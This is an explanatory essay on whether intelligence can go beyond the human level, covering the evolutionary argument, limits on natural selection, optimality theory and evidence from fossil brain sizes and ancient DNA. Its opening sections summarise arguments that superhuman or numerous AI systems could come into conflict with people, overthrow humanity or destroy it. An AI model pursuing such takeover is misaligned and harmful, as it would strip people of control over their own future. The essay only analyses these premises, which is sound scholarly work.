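# Can intelligence go beyond the human level? Evolution's limits, the comparison with flight, and whether intelligence is one thing

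## The question and the argument in outline

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation. Humans have more of it than any other animal. Philosophers and science fiction writers have long asked whether anything could have much more than humans, and the claim that something could is now a premise in an argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A common defence of that premise comes from evolutionary biology. The human brain evolved because it helped people leave descendants, and it evolved under tight limits, so it would be a strange coincidence if it were also as good at thinking as anything could be. Human intelligence need not be the upper limit, just as birds are not the limit of what is possible in flight.

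"Human level" is ambiguous, and is most useful when it means human performance on a stated task, with the comparison group named. In chess, for example, an average adult, a professional and the best player in history perform at very different levels. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that there is any human level "for forecasting, or anything else", because in every field a few people far exceed the average and others later exceed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the phrase differently in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning against building superhuman AI. They apply it to whatever quality lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build and maintain a technological civilisation. They point out that chimpanzees don't write even bad science papers. In this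 sense human level is a threshold, and the fact that humans have crossed it doesn't show how far beyond it intelligence can go.

Headroom is the gap between human performance and the best performance that is physically possible. It is enormous for multiplying long numbers, which a pocket calculator does far faster than any person, and zero for noughts and crosses, which an attentive child can play perfectly.

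Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Headroom above the human level supports the first premise but isn't strictly necessary for it. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a future in which millions of merely human-level AIs run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, and come into conflict with people through sheer numbers. How much headroom the case needs also depends on who is making it. Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), requires a system to think far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's premises, as described in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*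 (2023), require much less, only that the systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion.

Even if intelligence can go beyond the human level, it does not follow that anyone will soon build a mind that does. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats timing as a separate question, noting that the main arguments do not depend on such systems arriving within any particular period. Such a mind would not necessarily be dangerous either. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the step from superintelligence to risk also assumes that great intelligence does not bring benevolence with it, and a Kantian tradition in ethics holds that it might. An article for Human Progress argues that even a computer that surpassed human intelligence on every level would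 not automatically be cause for terror, because selfishness and aggression come from Darwinian evolution and not from intelligence. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare does not include the possibility of a superhuman system among what it considers the open questions about extinction. The questions it lists are how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

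### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about whether AI could "go beyond human intelligence" can be discussing different questions without noticing. They may be asking whether intelligence above the human level is possible, how far above that level it could go, whether machines can reach it, or how much advantage a mind would gain by getting there.

Almost nobody denies that performance on single tasks can exceed the human level. The dispute is over broad abilities such as scientific reasoning or political judgement. Few people deny outright that intelligence can go beyond the human level, though *Philosophy Now* has published an article titled *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*.

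Size is harder to discuss because it needs a unit, and speed is the easiest one to calculate with. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch billions of times a second while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They then assume, generously to the brain, that matching one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, which leaves a factor of 10,000. A mind with that advantage would get through a year of human thought in under an hour. They offer the figure as a lower bound on one aspect of what physics permits, not as a forecast of any particular machine. It also concerns only the pace of thought. Speed alone would not improve the quality of a person's thoughts, and nobody knows how to calculate how far that quality could rise.

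Whether the headroom exists and how large it is depend on what physics allows, while whether machines can reach it is a question about engineering. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, makes a similar distinction, asking how much more capable than humans AI could become and, separately, how easily it could acquire that capability. The distinction is easy to lose when one term covers both questions. Cappelen and colleagues use "technical plateau" for any future in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, whether because superintelligence is impossible or incoherent or because the science is too difficult. Someone who thinks the science is too difficult can still believe in vast headroom. Whether machines can reach the headroom also depends on how much time is allowed. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years, so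 they give less weight to complaints about today's language models, such as the shortage of human text to train them on.

The remaining question is how much advantage superior intelligence would give. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superiority on one or two dimensions might be decisive, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors, who overcame other societies without any notable difference in brain size or architecture. But if the brains were the same, the difference lay in technology and organisation, which is close to the position of two of the best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the property that matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans owe their power to their tools. They accept that AI capabilities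 will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they reject the idea that people must therefore lose control, partly because they expect people working with AI to keep pace with AI working alone.

### Four terms from evolutionary biology

Natural selection is the process in which inherited traits become more or less common depending on how well the organisms that have them reproduce. If green and brown beetles live on brown bark, birds spot and eat more of the green ones, so the brown ones leave more young. After enough generations, without anyone planning it, nearly all the beetles are brown.

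Selection tends to raise fitness, which is the contribution an organism's genes would make to later generations on average, setting aside luck. A fitter organism need not be stronger, healthier or cleverer. If one bird typically lays eight eggs and raises two chicks, and its neighbour typically lays five and raises four, the neighbour is fitter, other things being equal.

In a trade-off, improving one trait makes another worse. Human birth is the standard example. A bigger brain at birth needs a wider pelvis, but the pelvis also has to be suited to walking upright. According to an article in Inference, the apparent compromise is that babies are born with heads about as large as the birth canal allows, while their brains are still relatively undeveloped, so they are helpless.

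A local optimum is a design that no small change improves, though a very different design might be better. Legs may be an example. Small changes to a good leg mostly make it worse, and a half-formed wheel is useless, even though wheels work better than legs on hard flat ground. Selection works through variants that do well now, so it can stay at a local optimum indefinitely, while an engineer can discard a design and start again.

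### The argument

In its usual form the argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and favoured intelligence only where intelligence helped reproduction.
2. Selection was slow and worked under constraints: small steps, biological materials, a limited food supply, a narrow birth canal.
3. So human brains are unlikely to be the best possible at solving problems.
4. Machines escape many of those constraints.
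5. Flight is a precedent, because engineers have already built things that outdo what evolution produced.

The conclusion is that minds much more capable than ours are probably possible, and that machines are a plausible way to build them.

"Human-level is not the limit", an introductory text from the educational website AISafety.info, makes most of this argument in a few lines. It says that evolution cannot "think ahead" and that "Humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked", so there is no reason to expect them to be close to the most effective design. As precedents, it cites bulldozers, bridges and skyscrapers as well as aeroplanes. Bostrom makes the same point more sharply, calling humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". An older version of the argument, *Plenty of Room Above Us*, from the online book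 *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, denies that the human level is "a natural plateau for intelligence" and treats it as an accident of slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal.

The AI Futures Project supports the first step by observing that life on the African savanna put no particular pressure on anyone to achieve the best possible score in a forecasting contest. *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point about science and mental arithmetic, and adds that humans are a young species. It also illustrates the fourth step. Giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips, which may not be trivial, "but it's easier than expanding the human birth canal".

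Steps 1 and 2 make step 3 probable but do not prove it, and step 1 would not be enough alone. Selection never favoured running speed for its own sake either, yet cheetahs are extremely fast, because their speed is closely tied to their reproduction. If intelligence was tied as closely to reproduction among human ancestors, selection for it might have been strong too. The argument therefore depends heavily on the constraints in step 2. Even with them, it makes some headroom above human intelligence likely but does not establish how much.

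Step 4 shows that machines avoid certain known obstacles, but not that they face no others. For example, larger hardware does not help a designer who does not know what to run on it. Step 5 is an analogy, so its strength depends on whether thinking resembles flying in the respects that matter. None of the five steps addresses how much advantage a more capable mind would have over people. MIRI does have one line of evidence that does not depend on evolution, which is the record of tasks that computers have already taken over. By MIRI's account, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. That settles the question for Go, but how many other tasks are like it remains open.

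Critics raise four main objections to the argument. First, extra intelligence involves trade-offs with energy use, development and other abilities, so the human brain may be a better compromise than a list of evolution's handicaps suggests. Second, physics limits any thinking system, and machines cannot escape every such limit. For example, signals take longer to cross a larger brain, which *The Limits of Intelligence* in *Scientific American* illustrates with the elephant. Third, intelligence may be many abilities rather than one quantity, in which case "more intelligent than humans" may have no clear meaning. Kevin Kelly (2017) popularized this objection in *WIRED*. Fourth, some tasks have ceilings because their outcomes are partly random. Narayanan and Kapoor expect, for instance, that trained humans are near the best that anything could do at forecasting political events.

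## What natural selection maximises and why it stops short

Under natural selection, an ancestor's genes spread if she raised more children than her neighbours did. If slightly cleverer people reliably left more descendants, the genes that made them cleverer became more common, however well everybody was already coping. A popular version of the argument's first step is therefore mistaken in holding that evolution gave our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to survive and reproduce.

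Intelligence could therefore have kept rising long after it was "enough". It would stop rising when a little more intelligence harmed fitness as much as it helped.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let z stand for the amount of some problem-solving ability that an animal has. Suppose the ability raises the animal's expected number of descendants by a fraction 0.10(1 − e⁻ᶻ). Early improvements help a lot, later ones help less, and the total benefit never quite reaches 10%. Suppose also that each unit of ability costs a fixed fraction c, in extra food, slower growth and so on, so that the total cost is cz. With c = 0.02, the balance looks like this:

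| Ability (z) | Benefit | Cost | Net gain in descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 1.6 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 10.0% | −0.1% |

The net gain peaks where the slope of the benefit curve, 0.10e⁻ᶻ, equals c, which happens at z = ln(0.10/c) = ln 5, or about 1.6. An animal at z = 5 solves problems much better than one at z = 1.6, but it leaves slightly fewer descendants than an animal with none of the ability.

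If food becomes easier to find and c falls to 0.01, the peak moves to ln 10, or about 2.3. The problems and the possible brains are the same as before; only c has changed. The model sets no upper limit on z, so the value where selection settles doesn't show how high biology could go, let alone engineering. The popular wording is roughly right about the outcome but wrong about the reason, which is that more ability was possible but would have lowered fitness.

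The result depends on the shape of the curves. If an animal's main problem is outwitting rivals that are also getting cleverer, the benefit of extra intelligence may flatten later, and selection will then stop at a higher level.

The claim that natural selection maximises fitness is only approximately true. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) warn that it leads to errors if fitness means only an individual's own surviving offspring, since genes also spread by helping relatives who carry copies of them, and some spread by getting into more than the usual share of eggs or sperm. Nor does selection maximise the success of a species. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the same work, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) give the example of peafowl, which would probably be more numerous if males had a less burdensome way to advertise their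 health, but a male who grew a modest tail would find no mate. Some researchers think that human intelligence is also partly a display to attract mates. Robert Worden, a theorist at University College London, has proposed that language evolved because it showed off its speakers' intelligence. If so, selection for intelligence may have been stronger than the need to find food would suggest, though it would have favoured impressive talk more directly than correct reasoning.

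### Why selection misses improvements that would pay

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest asking anyone who proposes to enhance the human body, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. One good answer is that a trade-off has changed since the Stone Age. Another is that what people want differs from what raises fitness. Contraception is useful to people, but the ability to turn off fertility at will would lower fitness, so it is unsurprising that it never evolved. But some changes would have raised fitness even in the Stone Age, and selection still did not produce them.

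Natural selection stops short partly because it can't plan ahead, so each stage of a complex improvement has to bring a net benefit when it appears. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, imagines a new sense organ whose design requires 40 yes-or-no choices. The chance that one animal gets all 40 right by luck is about one in a trillion, so the organ can evolve only if partial versions of it are useful.

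The human appendix may persist for this reason. It is easily infected, and without surgery the infection can kill. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people would have been fitter without an appendix, but that a smaller one is more prone to infection than a larger one, so the first steps towards losing it would reduce fitness. They present this explanation as plausible, not established.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a clearer case of an inherited layout. It connects the brain to the voice box, a short distance in most mammals, but on the left side it runs down into the chest, loops under the main artery leaving the heart, and climbs back up the neck. The detour adds metres in a giraffe. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a fairly direct path past the blood vessels of the gills. As necks lengthened and hearts moved down, the nerve stretched in small steps that each did almost no harm.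 Rerouting it would have taken a large change to the embryo all at once.

The vertebrate retina is also oddly arranged. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind a layer of nerve cells and blood vessels, and the nerve fibres leave the eye through a hole that creates a blind spot. An octopus's eye has the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot. Few engineers would put a camera's wiring in front of its sensor, but the retina is a weaker example of poor design than the nerve, because its arrangement also puts the light-sensitive cells next to the tissue that nourishes them.

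Sometimes the way genes are inherited keeps natural selection from reaching the best outcome. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. It would be best for everybody to have exactly one copy, but sexual reproduction can't produce that result, because when both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of getting two.

How badly a population can get stuck depends on how much its genes interact. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, illustrate this with the NK model, a standard model of evolution in which the effect of one genetic change can depend on the rest of the genome. Their example is a bacterium with 5 million sites in its DNA, starting from a random sequence. If the sites don't interact, selection eventually corrects every site that starts out wrong, about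 three quarters of them, and reaches the best possible sequence. If every site interacts with every other, improvement stops after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, where L is the number of sites, or about 17 for this bacterium. The population is then stuck at a local optimum after selection has changed only about one site in 300,000.

Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 17 is not an estimate for them. But the model does show that the brain's design need not be close to the best possible just because most random changes to the brain or its genes do harm. In the strongly interacting case, every single change does harm even though almost the whole design is random.

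### Luck, bad mutations and time

Genetic drift, the random change in how common genes are, eliminates most helpful mutations soon after they appear. A new mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, because so few individuals carry it at first that bad luck can remove them all. When the advantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals breeding), drift outweighs selection. For human ancestors, with an effective population of about 10,000, that threshold is about 0.01%. In the model above, with c = 0.02, animals between about z = 1.5 and z = 1.7 differ in fitness by about that much or less, so drift could shift a population's z within that range.

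Drift is a weaker obstacle when thousands of genes affect the same trait, as they do for scores on intelligence tests. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a small population with 1,000 genes affecting one trait. Selection on each gene was so weak that the helpful version was only moderately more common than by chance, but together the 1,000 small biases moved the trait far outside the range expected from chance alone.

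New mutations also arise in every generation, and of those that affect fitness, far more are harmful than helpful. Selection takes time to remove the harmful ones, so every individual carries some. Early theorists concluded that a genome could maintain only about 1/μ working sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. Hledík and colleagues find that this limit can be much looser in sexual species when selection on each gene is weak. For typical populations, the length of the genome is then likely to matter more than this limit. Harmful mutations are therefore a good explanation of why nobody has the best possible combination of existing human genes, but a poorer explanation of why human brains in general aren't better.

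Time also limits what selection can achieve. Breeders use the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict R, the change in a trait's average over one generation. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. If the mice in a colony average 30 grams and a breeder mates only mice that average 34 grams, S is 4 grams. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation should average 32 grams.

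Natural selection on the human brain seems to have been far weaker. Bostrom and colleagues cite a selection differential for brain weight of 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. If the unit is a standard deviation, and heritability was again one half, brain weight would have taken 5,000 generations, or about 125,000 years, to rise by one standard deviation. Breeders can often achieve that much in fewer than ten generations. So the brain was probably not growing as fast as its genetics allowed. A simpler explanation is that most of the time, the benefits of a slightly bigger brain only slightly outweighed its drawbacks.

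Weak selection also makes individual genes slow to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to 50%. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it has an effect only in people who inherit two copies, but their figure fits a mutation that helps everybody who carries it. A truly recessive mutation would take far longer, because almost nobody has two copies while it is rare. Even 9,200 human generations is about 230,000 years. Climates, diseases and diets change in that time, so a population may be adapting to conditions that no longer exist.

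Selection also needs variation to act on. The statistician Ronald Fisher's general rule, which Barton (2016) summarises in lecture slides, is that average fitness increases in line with the additive variance in fitness, the part of the variation that offspring dependably inherit. When that variation runs out, improvement stops until mutation or the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction supplies more.

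### How much can selection add in a generation?

Several researchers have tried to put an upper limit on natural selection by counting in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. The simplest argument is in Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and the population is stable, on average only two of the 16 go on to reproduce. Cutting 16 possibilities to two means halving three times, so selection can supply at most three bits. With four children per couple, the limit would be one bit.

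The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a lower figure decades earlier by a different route. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, started from the substitutional load, Lₑ, which is the fitness a population loses while a better gene is replacing a worse one. The information gained per generation is Lₑ/ln 2, which comes to 0.29 bits for Kimura's value of 0.199. He inferred that value from an assumed rate of one gene replacement every 300 generations and a hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to keep the total load as low as possible. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura used the rate of 0.29 bits per generation to estimate that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits (about 12 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago.

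Worden's limit, first published in 1995, is log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species in which each pair has N offspring. It agrees with Yudkowsky's example, but Worden counts information in the visible traits of a species, not in its DNA. A species that goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit. The limit covers all traits together, from the immune system to the legs, so Worden expects the brain's share to be below one bit. In practice it may be much lower. Suppose the 40-choice sense organ evolves in ten stages, each of which gets four choices right and raises fitness by 2%. Each stage then needs about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, not counting the wait for the right mutations, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation.

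Worden estimates that, at an illustrative rate of a tenth of a bit per generation, animal brains have accumulated at most about 10 million bits of design in 500 million years. The rapid growth of the human brain has taken only about 2 million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years each. At the same rate, that gives 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Worden infers that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the main change was in brain size.

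The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999. In his model, each site in the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. Parents have twice as many children as the population can hold, and the less fit half die. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex. Sex shuffles the genes, which keeps producing children well above and below the average fitness, so removing the lower half raises the average by roughly the square root of the number of sites. For a genome of 10⁸ sites, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

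Worden calls it absurd for MacKay to assume that fitness is a sum of separate contributions from each letter of DNA. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, which is not such a sum, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product. This is less of a problem than Worden suggests, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. In the simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each helpful gene multiplies fitness by the same small factor, and the trouble Worden predicts does not appear. The serious difficulty is that a change that helps in one genome can do harm in another, as in the NK model. That is probably common when evolution builds a new organ and less common when it adjusts an existing one.

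Hledík and colleagues partly settle the dispute. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what chance alone would produce, and they prove that the gain per generation cannot exceed kNC. Here N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones, and C is a measure, in bits, of how much fitness varies within the population. The older limits lacked the factor N because they came from models without chance, which in effect describe very strong selection. Each unit of C yields only one bit when selection is strong enough to push a gene through the whole population in one generation, but it can yield up to N bits when selection is weak and spread over many genes.

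With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the limit for a sexual species is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. At that rate, selection could in principle specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains. Their result is only an upper limit, and the actual rate could have been far below it.

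It is also hard to measure how much information a genome has gained. At least 7% of human DNA is under selection that weeds out changes, and counting those sites would give about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. Peck and Waxman reject that method because in the NK result, every site looks important although selection has set hardly any of them.

This makes "evolution is slow" a less secure premise for the wider argument than it sounds. If Worden is right, the human brain is a lightly modified ape brain and selection has tried very few alternatives, but if the true speed was closer to the newer ceiling, selection could have done a great deal of fine-tuning. The number of bits also doesn't measure how good the resulting design is, because a few well-placed changes can matter more than thousands of others.

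### Where evolution comes close to perfect

Biologists have also found traits that are hard to fault, so a list of evolution's blunders can give a false impression. In optimality theory, which John Maynard Smith did much to develop, biologists treat an animal's behaviour or anatomy as the solution to a problem. They work out the best solution under the likely constraints and compare it with the animal's actual one. A classic example is how long male dung flies mate. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but the gains diminish and he loses time for finding the next female. Geoff Parker calculated that the best duration was about 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36.

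Such a match doesn't prove that selection always finds the optimum. Biologists use these models mainly to test whether they have understood the constraints, and when a prediction fails they usually look for a constraint they have missed. The method does assume that selection will overcome genetic or developmental constraints on a trait that matters enough, according to Orzack and Sober (1994) in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*. They note that its users tend to study traits with an obvious connection to reproduction, such as feeding behaviour and the ratio of sons to daughters.

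Evidence supports that belief under the right conditions. In 2002 researchers reported growing the gut bacterium *E. coli* on glycerol, a food it initially used inefficiently. After about 700 generations, the bacteria were growing at the maximum rate that a model of their metabolism had predicted. The population was huge, the generations were short, and the bacteria faced a single, simple demand that never changed.

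Selection has brought the eye's light-detecting cells close to a physical limit without correcting the layout of the retina. In the 1940s, physiologists at Columbia University found that people in the dark could see a flash when these cells absorbed only about five to fourteen photons, spread over hundreds of cells. A single cell must therefore be able to respond to one photon, the smallest possible amount of light, and so cannot be improved in that respect. The eye as a whole performs less well, since the cells absorbed only about a tenth of the photons that reached its surface in those experiments. The retina also still has its wiring in front of the cells that detect light.

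Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack on optimality thinking in 1979. They complained that biologists cut an organism into separate traits, invent a purpose for each, and invent another when the first proves wrong. They argued that some traits have no purpose of their own, like the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, which are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics fit those spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had built the arches to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection produces excellent adaptations, but argued that biologists have to show that a particular trait is an adaptation.

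### Is abstract reasoning that kind of trait?

Natural selection comes closest to perfection when a trait has had a large, direct effect on reproduction for a very long time, when the task has stayed the same, and when a series of small improvements can reach the best solution. Detecting dim light meets these conditions well. Animals have needed to do it for hundreds of millions of years, and a slightly more sensitive cell is slightly more useful at every stage.

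Natural selection has had little opportunity to optimise abstract reasoning. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that there has been little specific selection for literacy or formal mathematics, as opposed to the general ability to learn. They think fairly minor changes to the brain might improve both a great deal. On this view, a talent for algebra is a by-product of a brain that evolved for other purposes.

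The strongest reason for doubt is that general learning is old and useful. Animals have been learning for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had ample time to improve the cells and connections that do it. Reasoning about people, tools and prey must also have mattered to human ancestors, and a scientist presumably draws on the same abilities. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn against underestimating evolution, which has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't do with advanced technology. Individual brain cells may well be close to the best that living tissue allows. But good parts can be poorly arranged, as the retina shows, and nothing in our ancestors' lives tested the brain's whole arrangement on long chains of abstract argument. The brain is therefore much less likely to be near the limit at mathematics or science than at recognising a face or catching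 a ball.

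## Did evolution leave room above present human intelligence?

Natural selection can stop well short of what biology permits, but we can't infer from this where it stopped for humans. Two further arguments deal specifically with humans, one based on when civilisation began and the other on genetic differences among people alive today.

### The first species over the threshold

Bostrom called humans the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. Humans fill that niche "because we got there first", Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, and not because they are especially well adapted to it. If a lineage's intelligence rises slowly over millions of years, at some point it becomes just clever enough to start a civilisation. The civilisation then develops over thousands of years, far too fast for evolution to add much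 more intelligence, so the species is still close to the minimum when its members begin to wonder how intelligent they are.

According to Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?*, brains like a rat's took about 50 million years to evolve into brains like a chimpanzee's. The step from there to human brains took only about 5 million years and needed only minor changes in structure, and farming began just 12,000 years ago. The post argues that it would be a coincidence if the least intelligence that can produce a civilisation were also the most that is physically possible.

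The short form of the argument omits three premises: civilisation requires a minimum level of intelligence, our ancestors' intelligence was rising gradually when they reached that level, and civilisation followed before intelligence rose much further. The distance between present humans and the minimum is roughly the rate of increase multiplied by the delay before civilisation.

The way culture accumulates makes a threshold plausible. A group that forgets skills as fast as it invents them can stay at the same level indefinitely, but one that forgets slightly fewer can go from stone tools to cities with no further change in its brains. The balance also depends on how many people there are to remember skills and how often they meet their neighbours. A somewhat less intelligent species that lived in larger groups might also have built cities, so "stupidest possible" is probably too strong.

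### Brain size over three million years

We cannot measure intelligence directly from fossils, so most of the evidence on the second premise is skull volume. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, our relatives of 3 million years ago had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres (cc), similar to those of great apes, while *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500 cc. The average gain was about 0.3 cc every thousand years. At that rate, brains would have grown by about 4 cc since farming began, and by 90 cc in the 300,000 years since the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation in brain volume among people today, which is about 150 cc. So if growth was steady, even a very long delay would have left humans fairly close to the threshold.

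Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a burst of growth between 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, a long pause, and a second period of growth from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found a smoother pattern. After allowing for body size, they found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species, including our own. Both results fit the idea that brains in our lineage were still growing.

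Anthropologists disagree about which way human brain size has changed over the last few thousand years. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues analysed skull volumes and found that brains began to grow faster about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, then shrank within the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people may need less brain tissue when a society stores knowledge outside individual heads and makes decisions in groups, as ant colonies do.

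Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample. Of its 987 skulls, 578 came from the most recent century, and only 23 came from the period that mattered most, 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls by century, so that periods with many skulls no longer dominated, the shrinkage disappeared.

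DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives a single odd skull from a century with few samples as much weight as hundreds of skulls from another. In their revised collection, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cc, compared with about 1,304 cc for recent people, and they cited nearly 90 years of studies with similar results. They make a good case that brains have shrunk since the ice age, but a weaker one that the shrinkage dates to 3,000 years ago, because the collection still has few skulls from around that time.

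Neither side finds any trend in the volume of *Homo sapiens* brains between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago, although Püschel and colleagues count ours among the species whose brains grew fast. This makes Bostrom's argument harder to defend, because if the brain had reached its full size long before farming, it was not still growing when civilisation began.

Brain volume is a poor guide to ability, so intelligence may have kept rising without an increase in brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cc. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of our own ancestors but never farmed. If human brains did shrink, people did not necessarily become less intelligent, since their bodies shrank over the same period. But the shrinkage would mean that human biology has already supported brains about 12% larger than today's average,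 so there would be modest room for larger brains.

### Why farming came so late

The third premise, that civilisation followed quickly, has a more obvious problem. The earliest domesticated cereals are 11,000 to 12,000 years old, so our species spent about 96% of its history without farms.

Then farming began in many places. *Let's go fishing* counts at least eleven independent centres of domestication, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture* counts as many as 19, all between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago. People in Mexico grew maize and squash without contact with the wheat farmers of the Middle East. Genes for higher intelligence could hardly have become common in so many separate populations at about the same time.

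A change in climate could have affected all of them. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes ice-age climates as changing sharply over short periods until about 11,700 years ago, when the climate became more stable, warmer and wetter. *The Prehistory of Potyviruses*, a study of a family of plant viruses that spread alongside farming, endorses an argument by Peter Richerson and colleagues that the earlier climate was too changeable for anyone to domesticate plants or animals. On this view, humans had been capable of farming for tens of thousands of years before the climate allowed it, so their intelligence might be well above the minimum that civilisation requires.

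Defenders of Bostrom's argument reply that evolution is slow compared with the cycle of ice ages. The last glacial period ran from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, whereas the change from ape to human took millions of years. Even if the climate held our ancestors back for that whole time, their brains would have grown by only about 30 cc at the average rate. *Homo sapiens* also lived through a warm period of some 15,000 years just before that glacial period. Archaeologists have found no sign that anyone farmed then, which raises the question of why not, if those people had our abilities.

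Perhaps they were slightly less able, and another 100,000 years of evolution made the difference. Or they may have had the ability but lacked the knowledge or a large enough population. Archaeology gives some support to the second explanation, since farming seems to have grown out of older habits. People were gathering and tending wild cereals before the ice age ended. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* describes rapid population growth and large permanent settlements in south-west Asia both before and after farming started. Yet for thousands of years, the first farmers of the Middle East multiplied no faster than hunter-gatherers in western North America. Archaeologists have not agreed on why farming began.

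The reply therefore supports only part of the argument. Even a delay of 100,000 years is short by evolution's standards, so humans are unlikely to be far above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. But this doesn't establish that intelligence was still rising, since selection may have stopped raising it long before, once further gains no longer increased fitness. Inferring that humans are far from the maximum because they are near the minimum also assumes that the two have no reason to coincide. That assumption seems right, but it doesn't show how far apart they are.

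### Selection since the ice age

Geneticists can use ancient DNA to look for changes that skulls would not reveal. They can calculate a polygenic score for someone who died thousands of years ago. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait, using estimates from living people.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, did this with 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. Migration is the main source of error in such work, because a score can rise without selection when one population replaces another. They therefore tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict their genes after accounting for how closely everyone was related. The score for height had an overwhelming trend over time, which vanished after this correction.

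The trend for intelligence persisted. The score that predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The scores for years of schooling and household income also rose. The schooling result held up when Akbari and colleagues used effects measured in East Asia, which the European pattern of migration could not have distorted. They found no trend for brain volume.

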